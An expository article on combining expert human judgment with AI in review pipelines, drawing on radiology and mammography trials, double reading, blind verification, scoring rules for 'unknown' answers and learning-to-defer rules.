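Several recent experiments with radiologists follow the same pattern. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, asked 11 consultant radiologists to look at MRI scans taken without contrast dye and predict whether a tumour would light up with it. Scans taken with the dye supplied the answers. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

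| Who decided | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist who saw the model's answer | 74.3% |
| Model alone | 82.4% |
| Model that received the radiologist's answer and confidence | 84.1% |

Most of the model's advantage disappeared when the radiologist made the final decision, but none did when the radiologist's opinion was used as one more input. The difference between the last two rows is small enough that it could be due to chance. Radiologists normally see this feature on the scan with the dye, so the task was unfamiliar to them.

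In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans, with biopsies as the reference standard. With the AI's help, the radiologists did better than they had on their own but worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overruled it too often.

In the largest of these experiments, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. A reanalysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), puts their accuracy at 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

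Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as separate evidence from their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and then sees a high score that the same shadow produced, has counted the shadow twice. The predictions improved the radiologists' readings when the AI was confident but made them worse when it was unsure. The patient's history, which the AI didn't have, also improved the readings. The reference standard was the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. The AI used a method published in 2019, so the balance of benefit and harm might differ with a current system.

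Software doesn't always outperform people. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, found a sensitivity of 89% for software alone, 83% for unaided people and 88% for people with software, but had too few studies to establish a difference between them. On ordinary X-rays, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, results for software alone are inconsistent, and a study that checked the answers against CT scans favoured the radiologist. Designers therefore need to compare the person, the software and the combination on their own task before deciding which should make the final judgment.

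### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that fallible readers and fallible software can work well together comes from the MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for its roughly 106,000 women:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
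| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after screening did not detect them, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

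Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, so sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these extra cancers would have surfaced later and some might never have caused harm, but the trial has not yet shown how many belong to each group.

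*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes a procedure in which the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the software's output. Their reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in nine had a second reader.

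The trial probably succeeded partly because it assigned the second reader to the images that contained most of the cancers. In the study of software versions, the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. The trial also made use of automation bias by showing radiologists the scores, so that they would be more suspicious of high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This works if the scores are usually right. The trial compared whole procedures, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

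This approach is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one person reads the image, and that reader has just seen a reassuring number. In the same study of software versions, the software gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version did no better on interval cancers but gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, so a clinic that updates its software needs to recheck which images get two readers.

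### AI as a third reader

Another design keeps both radiologists and adds the software as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the software's results. If any of the three readers flagged a mammogram, a consensus meeting with access to the software's results decided whether to recall the woman.

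| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist (average) | 88 of 115 | 494 | 17.8% |
| Two radiologists | 105 of 115 | 689 | 15.2% |
| One radiologist and AI (calculated) | about 111 of 115 | 704 | 15.6% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 of 115 | 838 | 13.7% |

The software helped find ten more cancers, an increase of 9.5%, but also led to 149 more recalls and 861 more cases for the consensus meeting. The score in the last row is perfect only because the total of 115 leaves out cancers that none of the three readers flagged. The study did not follow the women long enough to count those.

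All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a lower-risk type, so some may never have threatened the patient. The radiologists found all 13 cancers that the software missed, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. This supports keeping people in the process, though four cancers are too few to establish a general weakness in the software.

Using the software independently may not be best. Lehnen and colleagues cite *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, in which radiologists who used AI during their first reading found 17.6% more cancers, though the range of uncertainty around that estimate includes 9.5%.

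### Double reading and arbitration

The effect of double reading depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Suppose each reader finds 80% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader decides | 80% | 95% |
| Recall if either reader is suspicious | 96% | 90.3% |
| Recall only if both are suspicious | 64% | 99.8% |
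| A third, equally good reader settles disagreements | 89.6% | 99.3% |

Only arbitration improves both measures. It requires a second reading of every image and a third reading of about a tenth. European guidelines recommend double reading for mammograms, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few breast radiologists.

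Real readers gain less than the table suggests, because they tend to miss the same cancers. In the German study, the average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers. If two such readers made independent errors, they would both miss about 6 of the same cancers, but in the real pairs both readers missed 10. An arbiter can't help with these, because only cases on which the readers disagree go to arbitration.

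### Blind verification

Blind verification hides the first examiner's answer from the second, which removes the pressure to agree that affected the FBI unit chief in the Mayfield case. It should be good at catching lapses, such as the false identifications that no second examiner repeated in the FBI's tests, but poor at catching errors caused by images that mislead everyone.

A blind check takes as long as the original examination, and the first examiner's conclusion is hard to hide. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer what the first one decided. The laboratory therefore has to mix in exclusions and inconclusive comparisons, which adds work but also gives it a chance to catch wrong exclusions. The second examiner also has to mark the features in the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print, so that the suspect's print doesn't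 influence which features they mark.

Experts can similarly review the labels used to train software. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, describe a collection of database questions that experts corrected in two to four independent rounds. The experts changed 61% of about 2,500 items, and models trained on the corrected items were 11–16% more accurate. This review takes a lot of expert time per item, so a large project might verify only its test set and a sample of its training data.

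### Recording the first answer and combining answers

A pipeline can require people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the prostate study, radiologists followed the AI more often when they saw its answer at the start, but they were not significantly more accurate. However, recording first did not help in the trial with the failing heart-sound system, and it would give up the time saved by showing the machine's answer from the start. In the brain tumour study, radiologists needed 31 seconds per case with the model's answer on the screen and 46 seconds without it.

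The better reason to record the expert's answer before they see the machine's is that it preserves independent evidence. The record shows how accurate the expert is without help and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the machine's. Software can also combine the two answers with a fixed formula, so nobody has to judge how much weight to give the machine's.

Averaging is the simplest formula, and it worked well for the face examiners that Phillips and colleagues tested. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* used a weighted average, giving the AI 70% of the weight when paired with junior doctors and 50% with senior ones. Senior doctors and the AI together were right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for the doctors alone and about 97% for the AI alone. The test used 100 cases, so the gain was one or two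 cases.

Votes can also help after people have seen the AI's answer. In the prostate study, a majority vote among AI-assisted radiologists could outperform the AI, although individual radiologists did worse than the AI. This takes several experts' time for each scan. Averaging also hides disagreement unless the pipeline keeps the separate ratings, because two strongly opposed ratings can have the same average as two middling ones.

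### Allowing "unknown"

Experts who must always give an answer have to guess when they are unsure, and their wrong guesses look like any other result. An "unknown" option prevents this, provided that experts don't use it to avoid every hard case. A scoring rule can set how sure they should be before answering. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and "unknown" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%.

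The benchmark Radiology's Last Exam now applies this idea to AI models. In its first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists diagnosed 83% of difficult cases correctly and the best model 30%. By the second version, the best model's raw accuracy nearly matched the radiologists', according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But this version also penalised confident mistakes, and the radiologists scored 989 of 2,000 points against the best model's 758. Several models would have scored much better by answering "I don't know" more often.

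The pipeline needs a next step for every case a reviewer marks "unknown." A wildlife project can photograph the animal again or leave the record out, but a hospital can't leave out a patient. The pipeline should also report how often each reviewer answers "unknown."

### Requiring outside evidence

Only outside evidence, such as a biopsy, a DNA sample or proof of where a suspect was, can correct a mistake that all the readers share. Such checks cost money and take time, and some carry risks for the patient, so it makes sense to require them where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The people running the pipeline should also check a small random sample of the other cases, or they will learn nothing about errors that nobody suspected.

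A later scan can help show whether an expert's diagnosis was right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) studied more than 100,000 scans from a hospital system that used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the patients' subsequent scans within 30 days. This suggests that some of the diagnoses were wrong, but doesn't prove it, because treatment may have dissolved a real clot and doctors don't rescan every patient.

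### Inserting cases with known answers

The radiologists in that hospital system rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking its findings. It is hard to tell which from hospital records, but researchers could find out with test cases.

A manager can check reviewers' accuracy by mixing images with known answers into their ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Some of these test images should come with a wrong answer from the machine, to measure how often reviewers accept its mistakes. The images must resemble the cases reviewers see in practice, and somebody must withdraw the test results before anyone acts on them.

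Measuring one person this way is slow. Suppose one image in 50 is a test and a radiologist reads 5,000 images a year. That gives 100 test images a year, perhaps 50 of them with cancer. If the radiologist misses 15 of the 50, the measured miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. Pooling ten radiologists would narrow the range for their average to roughly 26–34%. Adding many more tests would distort the measurement, because cancer would no longer be rare in the workload and radiologists would miss less of it than usual.

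Telling experts how accurate they have been may not be enough to make them more accurate. Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist their own accuracy, the AI's, and that of the two together. The radiologists then relied on the AI more, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. The experiment had eight participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The scores are still useful to whoever decides which cases each reviewer should get.

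### Sending a case to whoever is more likely to be right

Learning to defer uses such measurements to assign cases. The basic rule is to send a case to the person only if

P(person is right on this case) > P(machine is right on this case)

Suppose software gives low-confidence readings of two scans. Scan A shows an unusual implant that makes it hard for the software to read, but not for a radiologist. Scan B is badly blurred.

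| | Software's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan A | 70% | 90% | Radiologist |
| Scan B | 60% | 55% | Software |

A system that looks only at the software's confidence can't make this choice. If it defers everything below 75%, it sends both scans to the radiologist. If it defers everything below 65%, it sends only scan B, the one on which the radiologist is worse.

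The rule can also include the cost of the person's time. Review is worthwhile if

cost of a wrong answer × (machine's error rate − person's error rate) > cost of review

Agarwal and colleagues use $10 as the cost of having a radiologist read one patient's X-ray. For scan A, review lowers the chance of error by 20 percentage points, so it is worth $10 if a wrong answer costs more than $50. If false positives and false negatives have different costs, the calculation should include each separately.

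They applied a rule of this kind to their chest X-rays, with a third option of showing the radiologist the AI's prediction. The best policy gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only about half of the cases. Compared with having unassisted radiologists read everything, the most accurate policy made fewer harmful errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. These are calculations from experimental data, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they received only certain kinds of case. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a variant proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, a member of the team. The AI reads the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians read the others, seeing the AI's opinion only if they are unsure.

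Estimating how often a person is right requires their unaided answers on cases with an independent reference standard. The cases must include some that the software handles well, or the data won't show where the person is less accurate than the software. If their own answers serve as the standard, the person will always appear to be right, and the rule that assigns cases will send them every one. An accuracy of 90% measured on 100 cases of one kind has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Testing 20 kinds of case this way would require 2,000 answers from each reviewer. A change of software or staff makes some of these measurements obsolete.

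The rule can also only pick the better of two judges. Neither is good on scan B, so the sensible decision may be to repeat the scan.

### What a pipeline's report should state

Readers of a pipeline's results need enough information to judge its human stage. "Experts verified all labels" tells them almost nothing. An invented wildlife survey could report this instead:

| Information | Example |
| --- | --- |
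| Who reviewed | Four ecologists, who recorded their own answer before seeing the software's |
| Measured error on similar cases | 12% wrong (95% confidence interval 9–15%) on 400 photographs that the software had deferred, with species known from DNA; "unknown" counted separately |
| How they settled disagreements | Two ecologists judged each photograph independently, and a third decided the 9% on which they differed |
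| How uncertainty entered the result | The population estimate includes the range of error rates compatible with the test |

The last item is the easiest to leave out and can change the result most. Take the biologist from the beginning who labelled 585 of 10,000 photographs "cat", with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The number of photographs that really show a cat can be estimated as

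(585 − 0.05 × 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 100

But if specificity is 94.5%, the same 585 positive labels imply about 41 cat photographs, and if it is 95.5%, they imply about 158. The report should give this range along with the estimate of 100. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take more than 7,000 test photographs without a cat. If a project can't test that many, a second biologist could recheck the 585 positive labels instead, which is far less work and would remove many of the false ones.
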